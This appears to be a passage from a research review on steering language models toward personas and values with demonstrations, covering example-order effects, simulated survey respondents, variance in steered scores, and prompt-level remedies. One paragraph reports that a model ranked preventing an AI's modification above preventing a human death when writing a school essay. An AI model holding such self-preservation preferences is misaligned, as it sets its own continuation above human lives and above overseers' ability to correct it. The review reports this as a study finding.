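Demonstrations can also set the tone of a reply. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to answer 80 questions in each of six emotions, such as disgust or joy. A separate classifier labelled the emotion in each of the 480 replies, and Sahler and Jentzsch scored how well the labels matched the requested emotions, from 0 to 1.

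Sahler and Jentzsch tested whether order explained why two sets of six demonstrations scored differently. The first set, by one writer, had one demonstration for each emotion in alphabetical order and scored 0.785. The second, by another writer answering a different question, was arranged differently and scored 0.645. Putting the second set into alphabetical order by emotion raised its score only to 0.646. With 60 demonstrations, the same reordering lowered the score from 0.742 to 0.736.

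So the 14-point gap came from the examples themselves or the question they answered. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes models as highly sensitive to the order of examples. This test neither supports nor refutes that claim, since it covered only one alternative order for each set, on one old model.

The order of the examples was also unlikely to have much effect here because the model barely needed them. The prompt named the emotion in plain words, and the model scored 0.739 without any examples.

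By contrast, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* reports that changing only the order of the examples shifted a measure of conduct by about 13, 19 and 35 percentage points in three of four open models. Later examples had the most influence in those three models, and the fourth barely changed.

### Why some tests find so little

An order effect of up to 35 points is hard to reconcile with Choenni and Shutova's total, which was 73% both before and after shuffling. The measure may partly explain the difference, since the total could stay the same while many answers changed. The studies also used different models and numbers of demonstrations. Random shuffles can miss the large effects of deliberately grouping examples, as in the long prompts of Bertsch and colleagues.

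Another possible explanation is that order has little effect when the demonstrations all show the same values or conduct, because whichever one comes last pushes the model in the same direction. When the demonstrations conflict, a recency bias can decide the outcome. None of these experiments tested this hypothesis.

The recency-weighted model from the theory section makes it more precise. Let x_i be the amount that demonstration i would add to the log odds of a persona, and let w_j be the weight of position j. Over all orders of k demonstrations, the variance of the total is

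Σ(w_j − w̄)² × Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (k − 1),

where w̄ and x̄ are the averages. The effect of order therefore depends on how much the demonstrations differ from one another. With the earlier weights of 0.25 to 1, the invented respondent's four answers (+2, +2, −1 and −1 on the base-2 scale) give a standard deviation of 0.97. Four answers that all favour the same persona, at +2, +2, +1 and +1, give 0.32. Four equally strong ones give zero.

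Order can still matter when all four answers point the same way, if one is very informative and the other three are weak. In this model, agreement does guarantee that the total never changes sign, so no order can turn evidence for a persona into evidence against it.

The evidence fits the hypothesis only loosely. Choenni and Shutova's demonstrations came from one country's majority and often from closely related statements, so they may well have agreed with one another. A politician's 60 answers cover topics from wolves to nuclear power, and some probably suggest a "yes" on the free market while others suggest a "no". That could explain why Haller and colleagues found that the last answer mattered. But a model that just copied the last "yes" or "no" would produce the same result even if the politician's views were coherent.

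The toxic-language experiments used equal numbers of examples with opposite labels, yet the median effect of reordering them was small. In a classification task, a hateful example and a harmless one together show where the boundary lies, so they do not contradict each other. A good test therefore has to vary whether the labels are mixed separately from whether the examples conflict.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

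The World Values Survey would supply suitable material. For each target statement, an experimenter could use the survey data to estimate how strongly each answer to the other questions predicts agreement with it. If saying that religion is important is twice as common among people who agree with the target statement as among those who disagree, that answer contributes +1 on the base-2 scale. These contributions come from people's answers, so they don't depend on the model being tested. Adding them up is only an approximation, because survey answers carry overlapping information.

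The experimenter would then build sets of four answers, each set from a real respondent. In half of the sets, all four answers would point the same way with similar strength. In the other half, two would point each way. Both kinds of set need the same total evidence, because order effects are harder to see when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, four answers at +0.5 have the same total as the invented respondent's +2, +2, −1 and −1. Under the recency weights, the consistent set gives the persona a probability of 0.70 in every order, while the mixed set gives between 0.46 and 0.87, depending on the order.

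Labels need a separate manipulation. Rewriting "Most people can be trusted" as "Most people cannot be trusted" turns the answer "Disagree" into "Agree" and leaves the opinion roughly the same. With such rewriting, the experimenter could give half of the consistent sets a single repeated label and the other half two of each, and do the same for the mixed sets. (People don't always answer reversed questions in exactly opposite ways, so it would be best to use pairs that a survey has tested.)

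Four demonstrations have only 24 possible orders, so it is feasible to test them all. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) did this for a language-understanding task on OPT-6.7B, an older open model. The average estimated contribution of a demonstration rose steadily towards the end of the prompt and was about 2 percentage points higher in last place than in first. Repeating the analysis with opinions would show whether recency affects all answers or mainly the conflicting ones.

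Each set needs a default order for a fair comparison. All the examples can be sorted alphabetically, as Li and colleagues do for tasks with written answers. Grouping them by label, as they do for classification, would tie the labels to positions here. With 100 target questions, four kinds of set and 24 orders, the experiment takes 9,600 prompts. Swapping the answer choices under the target question doubles that, and repeating some identical prompts would measure how much the model varies when the order stays the same. For each prompt, the experimenter should record the option that the model chose and the log odds of the respondent's real answer.

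If order matters because the evidence conflicts, results should vary much more across the 24 orders for the mixed sets, whatever their labels. If models copy recent labels, results should vary more for the sets with two labels, even when all four opinions agree. Both explanations could be true, and the design would show how much each contributes. If results varied as much for the consistent sets with a single label as for the rest, both explanations would be wrong, and earlier tests would more likely have found small effects because their measures were too coarse.

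## Questionnaires and simulated respondents: how reliable is a steered value score?

The experiment proposed above would track individual answers across 24 example orders, but most people who give a model a value questionnaire want a score, such as how highly a simulated person rates tradition. A change elsewhere in the prompt can move that score if it pushes many answers in the same direction. Most of the questionnaire studies below use no demonstrations. They vary the conversation, the task or the answer choices, so they suggest how far a value score can move for reasons other than example order.

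### Values after small talk

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures of stability from psychology. Rank-order stability is the degree to which characters keep their order on a given value when the topic of conversation changes. If one character values tradition more than another after a chat about chess, the same should hold after a chat about poetry. The score is the correlation between the two rankings of the characters, averaged over values and all pairs of topics. Ipsative stability is the degree to which a single character's values keep their order, for example whether Gandalf ranks benevolence above power in both conversations.

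In one study, 21 models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. After three messages on grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, each model filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values with 40 items. None of these topics should change anyone's values. Yet the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20 on the fictional characters, and longer conversations lowered stability further. If a character's score is a stable part plus noise, a correlation of 0.43 means that noise made up more than half of the variation between characters.

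Mixtral did much better without a persona, with an ipsative stability of 0.84. The two results are compatible because a model that always puts benevolence above power has a stable profile even if it ignores every persona. Such a model would not have a high rank-order stability, because the differences between its characters would be noise, and their ranking after one conversation would not predict their ranking after the next. Rank-order stability is therefore a better measure for steering than the flip rate, on which a model can score well by ignoring the persona. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the measures are still useful.

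### The task around the question

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task around a value question. They asked five models to choose between two countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes, a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. They told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or gave it no setting. They repeated every pairing of 15 countries 20 times and used the choices to rank the countries for each trait and setting.

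For Llama-3.3-70B, they also reran everything with slightly different wording, such as asking the model to "compose" a Reddit post instead of "write" one. Rewording significantly changed 40 of 450 country ranks (8.9%), and changing the setting changed 320 of 900 (35.6%).

These percentages don't measure the size of the changes, because more repeats make smaller shifts statistically significant. But changing the setting also produced larger shifts than rewording did. On the four subjective traits, countries of the Global North ranked on average 2.68 places above those of the Global South when the prompt gave no setting, and 0.67 places above them in a vlog script. Rewording never changed this gap by more than about a third of a place. However, the rewording was mild and there was only one alternative version, so a bolder paraphrase might have had a larger effect.

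More capable models were not steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama-3.1-8B the least.

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving lives or preventing an AI's shutdown. The overall rankings were similar across the five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the relative value of two outcomes varied. For the median pair, the largest ratio between their values was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three settings.

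Some of this may be reasonable. People post things on Reddit that they would leave out of a school essay, and a model may be inferring what its user wants to publish. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this inference from a change in the model's own preferences. Their prompts also contained no examples of anyone's opinions. Four answers from a particular respondent might keep the model's answers close to that person's views in every setting, or the setting might override them. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

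### Two findings on option order that seem to conflict

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, everyday decisions that involve values, such as whether to pay more for a flight with lower emissions. When they tried three other orders of the answer choices on two of the tasks, all six models chose substantially different options. They report the sizes of these shifts only in plots. The models' choices were not close to those of 100 American crowdworkers in any order. Paraphrasing the prompt, also tried on two tasks, usually changed nothing.

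*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were generally steadier when the answer choices were reordered. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test as 20,000 invented personas, with the choices from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" in four different orders. The test's 62 statements place a respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Reordering the choices moved the average position of Llama-3.1-70B by about 0.10 on the economic axis and 0.05 on the social one, while Mistral-7B moved by 1.27 on the social axis. Zephyr-7B was an exception to the pattern, with a better overall stability score than Llama-3.3-70B.

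This advantage disappeared when Bernardelle and colleagues reworded the instruction. Llama-3.1-70B then moved by 0.40 and 0.54 on the two axes, and its stability score fell from 0.925 to 0.677, below Llama-3.1-8B's 0.730.

The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. The Political Compass study averages over 20,000 personas and 62 statements, which lets opposite shifts cancel out. Arunasalam and colleagues measured how often a model picked each option in one decision, with no other questions to cancel a shift. Their options were also unlike one another, whereas the four levels of agreement have a natural sequence that a model can recognise in any order. The studies also used different models. I would not conclude from the Political Compass result that a large model gives a particular persona the same answer in every option order.

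Neither study can replace a test of demonstration order, because reordering the choices changes the question itself rather than how the model processes the demonstrations before it. The order of the choices still matters when designing a steering experiment. If swapping the choices moves a steered score by 5 points, then a 5-point difference between two orders of demonstrations means little unless the experimenter has balanced the order of the choices in both.

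### Simulated people with a record of answers

In experiments by Choenni and Shutova and by Haller and colleagues, real answers helped models predict how national majorities and individual politicians would answer. Many simulated surveys have no real answers to start from. Instead, the researcher describes a person by traits such as age, sex and income, and the model answers the questionnaire one question at a time. Some of the model's own earlier answers are included in the prompt and serve as the demonstrations.

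*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested six models in this way to see whether the simulated population contained people like the real ones. It used 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies, a survey about voting and politics. Each prompt included up to three earlier answers.

Simulated respondents can match a population's distribution of answers to every question and still not resemble the people in it. Suppose half of a population agrees with all of 100 statements and the other half disagrees with all of them. A generator that picks each answer by coin toss reproduces the even split on every question, but each of its simulated respondents agrees with about 50 statements, which nobody in the population does.

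Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare whole sets of answers. For every real respondent, they find the distance to the most similar simulated one, and they take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation matches badly. They divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real respondent to the most similar other real respondent:

coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → other real).

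A second sample of real people scores about 1, and higher values are worse.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
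| The same models, with each question's distribution corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which treat a person's answers as unrelated to each other. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because both statistical methods were fitted to the real answers of the people they had to match. After the correction in the last row, which gives the models the same information about each question, they did slightly better than independent draws. So the models capture some of how opinions go together, but less than a simple model of pairwise correlations does.

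The models failed in different ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B simulated people whose answers stayed close to typical sets, so unusual respondents had no match. On the Election Studies, Qwen3.5-9B simulated people unlike anyone in the sample. Simulating far more people helped only a little. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the gap for three open models was still between 1.09 and 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey data.

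Putting all of the earlier answers in the prompt, instead of three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys, even when the model had written those answers itself. The gap never became as small as the correlation model's.

These figures measure how well one population covers another. They don't measure the accuracy of predictions about one person, and they can't show how well a real person's answers would steer the same models.

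Choenni and Shutova varied the order of past answers to test its effect, as did Haller and colleagues. Kumagae and Kaneko instead drew a random order of questions for each simulated respondent. This keeps one unlucky order from distorting the whole population, but it does not measure how much another order would have changed a given respondent's answers. If the models are sensitive to order, randomising it also adds differences between simulated people that could be mistaken for human diversity.

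Order may matter more when the model's own survey answers are added to later prompts than when the prompts use a fixed list of real answers. If a question moves earlier, the model has fewer previous answers to draw on and may answer it differently. That new answer then goes into later prompts as evidence about the person, so reordering the questions also changes the content of the demonstrations.

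### Splitting the variation in a score

Suppose a researcher reports that five demonstrations raise agreement with a target group by 8 percentage points. The score of any single prompt depends on which demonstrations it contains, on their order, and on chance when the model picks its words. If these three sources vary independently, the variance of an average score is

σ_S²/m + σ_O²/(mn) + σ_E²/(mnr),

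where m is the number of sets, n the number of orders per set and r the number of times that each prompt runs. σ_S is the standard deviation between sets, σ_O between orders of the same set, and σ_E between repeats of the same prompt.

Take invented values of 6, 5 and 3 points. A single prompt then has a standard deviation of √(36 + 25 + 9) ≈ 8.4 points. More prompts reduce it by very different amounts, depending on what the researcher varies:

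| Design | Runs | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, once | 1 | 8.4 |
| One prompt, 40 times | 40 | 7.8 |
| One set in 40 orders | 40 | 6.1 |
| Ten sets in four orders each | 40 | 2.1 |
| 40 sets in one order each | 40 | 1.3 |

An 8-point effect can't be measured reliably with one prompt. Even if the researcher knows the unsteered score exactly and the errors are normally distributed, the effect would appear to have the wrong sign in about one such experiment in six. Averaging over 40 orders of the same five demonstrations still leaves a standard deviation of 6.1 points, because the error from the choice of demonstrations doesn't average out. With the same number of prompts split into ten sets of demonstrations in four orders each, the effect is nearly four standard deviations from zero.

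The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the effect of order from that of selection, because each set appears only once. Running ten sets in four orders each makes it possible to separate them. Scores within a set vary because of order and chance, and rerunning a few identical prompts shows how much of that variation is chance. Some of this variation remains in the set averages, so the spread between them overstates the effect of selection and needs a correction. In the invented case, set averages over four orders would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points instead of the true 6.

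On tasks with right answers, Li and colleagues found that the order and the selection of examples each contributed about 2 points. I know of no published work that separates these two effects for a steered value score.

The 6 points of variation between sets count as error only if the claim is about more than one particular set. A developer who will always use the same five demonstrations needs to know only what those five do. Someone who says that "five examples" steer a model by 8 points is also making a claim about other sets, so the variation between sets is part of the uncertainty.

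### A significance test for simulated surveys

Simulating more people does not make up for using a small number of prompts, as Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested in a product that a customer had mentioned, using 50 paraphrases of a sentence about buying sneakers. They then split the paraphrases in half and compared the halves as if they were different messages. Any significant difference between the halves is a false alarm, because the paraphrases all have the same meaning.

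A common choice for such data is the sign test, which counts how many people prefer each message and calculates how often coin tosses would give such a lopsided count. At the usual 5% level, the test should give a false alarm in 5% of experiments. With 50 shoppers simulated by four Mistral models, it gave one in 44% to 68% of experiments.

The test assumes that the shoppers are independent, but a paraphrase can push all of them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe write the probability p_ij that shopper i says "Yes" to paraphrase j as

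logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij,

where logit means log odds, p_i is the shopper's usual chance of saying "Yes", u_j is the push that paraphrase j gives to everybody, and ε_ij is its effect on that shopper alone. In the nine models where they could estimate it, the shared push accounted for 9% to 48% of the variance that the paraphrases caused. Fifty shoppers who all read the same five paraphrases are therefore not fifty independent observations.

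The published model mistakenly gives both messages the same shift u_j. That shift would cancel in a comparison of the messages, so the sign test would not produce too many false positives. Excess false positives occur when each message has its own paraphrases, as in the experiment.

Their replacement is a permutation test that treats the paraphrase as the unit of evidence:

1. For each paraphrase j, average the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and repeats. Call it d_j.
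2. Average the d_j to get the overall difference T.
3. Flip the sign of each d_j at random and recompute the average, many times over.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as T.

With 50 shoppers and the same Mistral models, this test raised false alarms in 2% to 8% of experiments.

The test should also work with sets of demonstrations in place of paraphrases, though Helm and Priebe did not vary demonstrations. Each d_j would be the steered score for one set, averaged over its orders, minus a precisely measured unsteered score. The test assumes that if steering had no effect on average, a set would be as likely to raise the score by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. Suppose ten sets give differences of 15, 2, 9, −3, 12, 7, 16, 4, 10 and 8 points, which average 8. Of the 1,024 ways to assign signs to these numbers, six give an average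 at least that far from zero, so the p-value is about 0.006.

With too few sets, the test can't produce a significant result. Five differences have 32 sign patterns, and two of these, the original and its mirror image, always give an average as extreme as T. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, however many people the researcher simulates. Helm and Priebe claim that enough simulated people will reveal a real effect with any number of paraphrases, but this is wrong at the 5% level for five or fewer. They do report some significant results with five, probably because they sampled the sign patterns at random instead of counting all 32.

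Their advice on how to divide a fixed number of queries between paraphrases and repeats agrees with the variance calculation. For the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model with 50 shoppers, 20 paraphrases with five repeats each detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 67% of experiments, compared with 16% for five paraphrases with 20 repeats each, although the floor on the p-value exaggerates this contrast. But adding paraphrases doesn't remove the effect of the choice of model. The Mistral model preferred sneakers, while a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

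### A reliable average and an unreliable respondent

Testing more prompts gives a researcher a more precise average, but it doesn't bring the score from a user's single prompt any closer to that average. In the invented example, a researcher who tests ten sets of demonstrations, each in four orders, can estimate the average effect of steering to within about 2 points. A user who writes one prompt with five demonstrations still gets a score that typically differs from that average by 8.4 points.

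The difference also shows up in rank-order stability. Suppose a model simulates many respondents whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If two researchers each use one prompt per respondent, with different demonstrations in different orders, their scores will correlate at about 100 / (100 + 70) ≈ 0.59. If each averages ten sets in four orders, the correlation for the same model rises to about 0.96. The 0.96 figure applies to a study that can run 40 prompts per person, while 0.59 applies to an assistant that has to act on a single list of its user's past answers.

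How far errors average out also depends on whether users share a prompt. If every user supplies different demonstrations, the errors partly cancel across users, and the overall average can be accurate even if the model imitates many individuals' views poorly. If a company puts the same five demonstrations before every conversation, only the chance variation between replies cancels. Every user gets the same deviation, typically 7.8 points in the invented case, and surveying a million conversations would measure that deviation precisely but not reduce it.

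## Tests of remedies in the prompt

A user with a single list of someone's past answers can try four remedies without changing the model's weights: search for a good order, correct the model's bias under the current order, combine results from several orders, or replace the examples with a description. Researchers have tested the first three mostly on tasks with right answers, and the fourth on values and personality.

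### Searching for a good order

Lu and colleagues wanted to choose an order without any labelled data. Bad orders usually made a model repeat one label, so they looked for orders under which its labels were well spread:

1. Put the four demonstrations in all 24 orders, and have the model continue each prompt with new examples of its own, such as invented film reviews.
2. Throw away the labels that the model wrote, and pool the invented inputs.
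3. Under each order, have the model label the whole pool. Compute the entropy −Σ p_v log p_v, where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v, and keep the four orders with the highest entropy.

They call this score GlobalE. A second score, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities on each separate input, so it penalises overconfidence. If each of the 24 orders contributes one input, the procedure generates 24 texts and runs 576 classifications. Across eleven tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% relative to the average order, and LocalE by 9.6%. On film reviews, the largest GPT-2 model scored 66.8% with an average order, 81.8% with the orders that GlobalE picked, and 86.1% with the four orders that turned out to be best. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the figures were 78.0%, 80.2% and 89.8%.

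GlobalE works only if the right answers are spread evenly over the labels, an assumption that *LAMPO* (2024) states explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for film reviews, but a survey respondent may agree with three statements out of four. If an order led the model to match that rate, its answers would have an entropy of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an order that led it to agree half of the time. GlobalE would choose the second order because its entropy is higher, even though it misrepresents the respondent.

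Li and colleagues used labelled data instead. They tried 128 random orders on 1,000 development questions, kept the most accurate one, and scored it on 500 other questions. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach more than 98% of the accuracy of the best order, and about 250 development questions worked nearly as well as 1,000. Even this smaller search requires 4,000 to 8,000 predictions on labelled questions for each set of demonstrations.

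The 98% needs a comparison with the average order. Here are their scores with 128 orders, averaged over eleven models for GSM8K and twelve for the other tasks:

| Task | Average order | Chosen order | Best order in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT Topics | 51.1 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| NYT Locations | 44.1 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| DBPedia | 67.4 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 42.6 | 44.3 | 46.4 |

On the three classification tasks, an average order already reaches 91% of the best order's accuracy, and the search recovers about 4.6 of the remaining 5.6 points. In mathematics, an average order reaches 92% of the best order's accuracy and the chosen order reaches 95%, so the search recovers less than half of the possible gain. The gains also vary by model. Nearly half of the improvement on DBPedia comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 32.6% to 63.7%. Gemma-7B did slightly worse there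 with its chosen order (83.8%) than with an average one (84.7%).

Good orders did not transfer between tasks. Models averaged 14.8% on competition mathematics with a random order and 14.5% with the order that had worked best on school mathematics. This is unsurprising because the two tasks use different demonstrations, so only the shuffle carries over, such as "put the alphabetically third problem first". A shuffle that works well for one survey respondent's answers is probably no better than a random one for another's.

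### Learning which examples belong early

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search more cleverly by learning a probability distribution over orders. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each demonstration i a score θ_i and fills the prompt from the top. At each position, the probability of choosing demonstration i is

exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j), with the sum over the demonstrations not yet placed.

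At first all scores are equal, so every order is equally likely. In each of 15 rounds, the program draws 15 orders, measures their accuracy on labelled questions, keeps the best three, and adjusts the scores to make orders like those more likely. At the end, it draws ten orders from the learned distribution and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of questions. One version mixes four such distributions, because a single distribution cannot represent a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second".

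The table shows average accuracy on five classification tasks. Random search tried the same number of orders. The last column is for the version with four distributions.

| Model and number of demonstrations | Original order | Random search | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
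| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 79.9 |

In most rows, random search accounts for the larger part of the gain. Four demonstrations have only 24 possible orders, and 225 random draws would almost certainly include all of them, so the learned distribution is unlikely to produce an order that random search missed. Yet on GSM8K with four demonstrations, Qwen scored 36.1% with random search and 40.9% with the learned distribution. The difference may come from chance or from how each method used the labelled questions.

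Batorski and Swoboda also tested GlobalE on these models. With eight demonstrations, Qwen scored 72.6%, the same as with the original order. However, they describe GlobalE as favouring orders that make the model consistently confident, but Lu and colleagues define it differently, so this may not be a fair test of the original method.

Both labelled searches need far more answers than one person is likely to have given. Batorski and Swoboda used a pool of 1,000 labelled questions, and even the 250 that Li and colleagues found sufficient would be a very long questionnaire. A search is more practical when the target is a country or a party, because survey results for these may cover several hundred questions.

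### Correcting the bias of a prompt

Calibration adjusts the model's answer without changing the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues replace the question at the end of the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A" and record the probability of each label. For each real question, they then divide each label's probability by its recorded probability and choose the label with the highest result.

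With one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review a 58% probability. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives calibrated scores of 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". In effect, the threshold for "Positive" has moved from 50% to 61.8%. Every change to the demonstrations or their order requires a new measurement. This takes only one extra query, or three in the main experiments, which averaged over three empty inputs.

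Calibration produced large gains on the models of the time. With four demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on news topics rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Lu and colleagues calibrated a GPT-2 model under different orders of the same demonstrations and found that accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders. Calibration applies the same correction to every question, so it can't remove an order effect that raises the probability of "Positive" for one review and lowers it for another.

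The result also depends on the choice of empty input. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a worse problem in tasks with two sentences. If both the question and the proposed answer are "N/A", the match may push the model towards predicting that the answer fits, so the supposedly neutral input adds its own bias.

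A neutral input is hard to define for values. A model imitating someone who agrees with most statements should lean towards "Agree" even when the statement is replaced with "N/A". Calibrating on "N/A" would remove that lean along with the model's own bias, because it assumes that a person with no statement to judge would be equally likely to agree or disagree.

Zhou and colleagues avoid empty inputs by averaging the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled questions and subtracting the average from each score. This worked well on their classification tasks, but for values it again relies on the assumption that a respondent agrees about as often as they disagree. Suppose a respondent agrees with eight statements out of ten and the model predicts all ten answers correctly, with log odds for "Agree" of +2 on four statements, +0.5 on four and −1 on two. The average is +0.8, and subtracting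 it changes the four correct predictions at +0.5 to an incorrect "Disagree".

A safer version would correct only the differences between orders. The experimenter would run the same batch of questions under several orders, find the average log odds of "Agree" for each order, and shift each order's predictions to make the averages equal. This would need no neutral question and wouldn't force the respondent to agree half the time. It would not remove bias that all the orders share, or order effects that vary from question to question.

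### Averaging a sample of orders

Averaging the model's predictions over all orders never raises the expected squared error, as Wakayama and Suzuki proved, but five demonstrations have 120 orders and few users will pay for 120 runs per question. A sample is usually enough. If the probability of "Agree" has a standard deviation of s across all N orders, then the average over n different random orders differs from the full average by a typical amount of

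(s / √n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1)).

With s = 15 percentage points and N = 120:

| Orders sampled | Typical distance from the full average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few orders. Going from one run to ten removes about 10 points of error, and the next 110 runs remove fewer than 5.

Averaging over carefully chosen orders can work better than averaging over random ones. With four demonstrations, a user can take one order and rotate it, moving the first demonstration to the end each time, so that every demonstration appears once in every position. In the recency-weighted example from the theory section, the four rotations of the original prompt give base-2 log odds of −0.25, 1.25, 2.75 and 1.25. Their average is 1.25, the same as the average over all 24 orders. Real models also respond to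 which demonstrations are next to each other, so rotation would not cancel every order effect, but it takes no more computation than using four random orders.

Averaging the model's probabilities across example orders can give a different result from taking a majority vote. Suppose that five orders give "Agree" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10. The majority vote is "Agree", although the average probability is only 0.37. Voting discards the model's confidence, which matters especially when the target is a distribution of opinion. Some commercial models return only text, so their users would have to run each order several times to estimate its probabilities.

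Averaging over orders helps much less with free text, such as an essay in the persona's voice, because two essays can't be averaged. The closest equivalent is to average the probability distributions over whole texts, and sampling from that average is the same as picking an order at random and generating an essay under it. No single order dominates across many essays, but each essay is still affected by the order it was written under.

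Someone with access to the model's probabilities could instead average them across the orders at every token. But if half of the orders lead the model to write as a religious communitarian and the other half as a secular individualist, the essay may begin in one persona and continue in the other. Asking a model to merge several drafts may weaken or drop the opinions on which they differ. The merging prompt also has to present the drafts in some order, which may itself affect the result.

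### Replacing the examples with a description

A short description of the person contains no demonstrations to reorder. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) automatically optimises such a description, a first-person "self-reflection" of about 50 tokens for one trait. For the value of security, it might include "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics."

GPT-4o first writes ten candidate descriptions, which the target model improves over five rounds. Each round has two parts. In the first, the model predicts how a person who fits each candidate would behave, then writes a merged description that accounts for this behaviour using only details that the candidates share. In the second, the model answers a set of questions with the merged description in the prompt. An evaluator scores how strongly the answers express the trait, and the model proposes new descriptions. The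 highest-scoring one goes into the next round. The objective is therefore the sum of a term for compactness and a term for how strongly the description brings out the trait.

Bai and colleagues tested the result on three questionnaires and five other tasks, including arguing about controversial topics, writing stories and completing morally loaded sentences. The scores below are averages over all eight tests, scaled to 100.

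| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.5 | 60.9 | 57.3 |
| Examples most similar to the question | 58.7 | 54.5 | 59.3 |
| Examples chosen by PICLe | 72.4 | 71.4 | not tested |
| Invented life story | 74.5 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| Description from a general prompt optimiser | 77.7 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| IROTE | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Examples chosen by similarity did worse than no steering on both small models. (PICLe's individual scores on Qwen average 75.5, not the published 72.4, so its real deficit against IROTE may be about 4.5 points. It would still rank below IROTE.)

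Examples look much less effective here than in Choi and Li's tests, where three demonstrations raised agreement from 65.5% to 88.1%. This is probably because the tests differed. Choi and Li used the same kind of yes-or-no statement for demonstrations and test questions, whereas Bai and colleagues optimised on some questionnaires and tested on others, or on tasks that weren't questionnaires. One moral questionnaire has items that begin "Whether or not", while its successor has statements with phrases such as "I think". On the successor, Qwen scored 7.99 out of 10 without steering, 8.00 with PICLe and 8.97 with IROTE. Examples seem to steer well when the new question resembles them, but a description carries over better to other tasks.

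These tests give higher scores for stronger expression of a trait, so the most extreme character scores best. That makes the score a poor measure of how well a model imitates a real respondent, who may care about security only moderately. IROTE's lead doesn't show that its descriptions would predict such a person's answers better than five of their actual answers would.

Bai and colleagues varied the length of the description and found that 50 tokens generally worked well, while much shorter or longer descriptions did worse. Their conference paper reports no test of other wordings or of reordering the items in the descriptions, which are often numbered lists. Replacing the demonstrations with a description removes one source of order sensitivity, but the results could still depend on the description's wording or the order of its items.

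### Several values in one instruction

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, optimise an instruction to express several values at once. They call one combination of values Confucianism (benevolence, conformity, tradition and security) and another modern liberalism (universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation).

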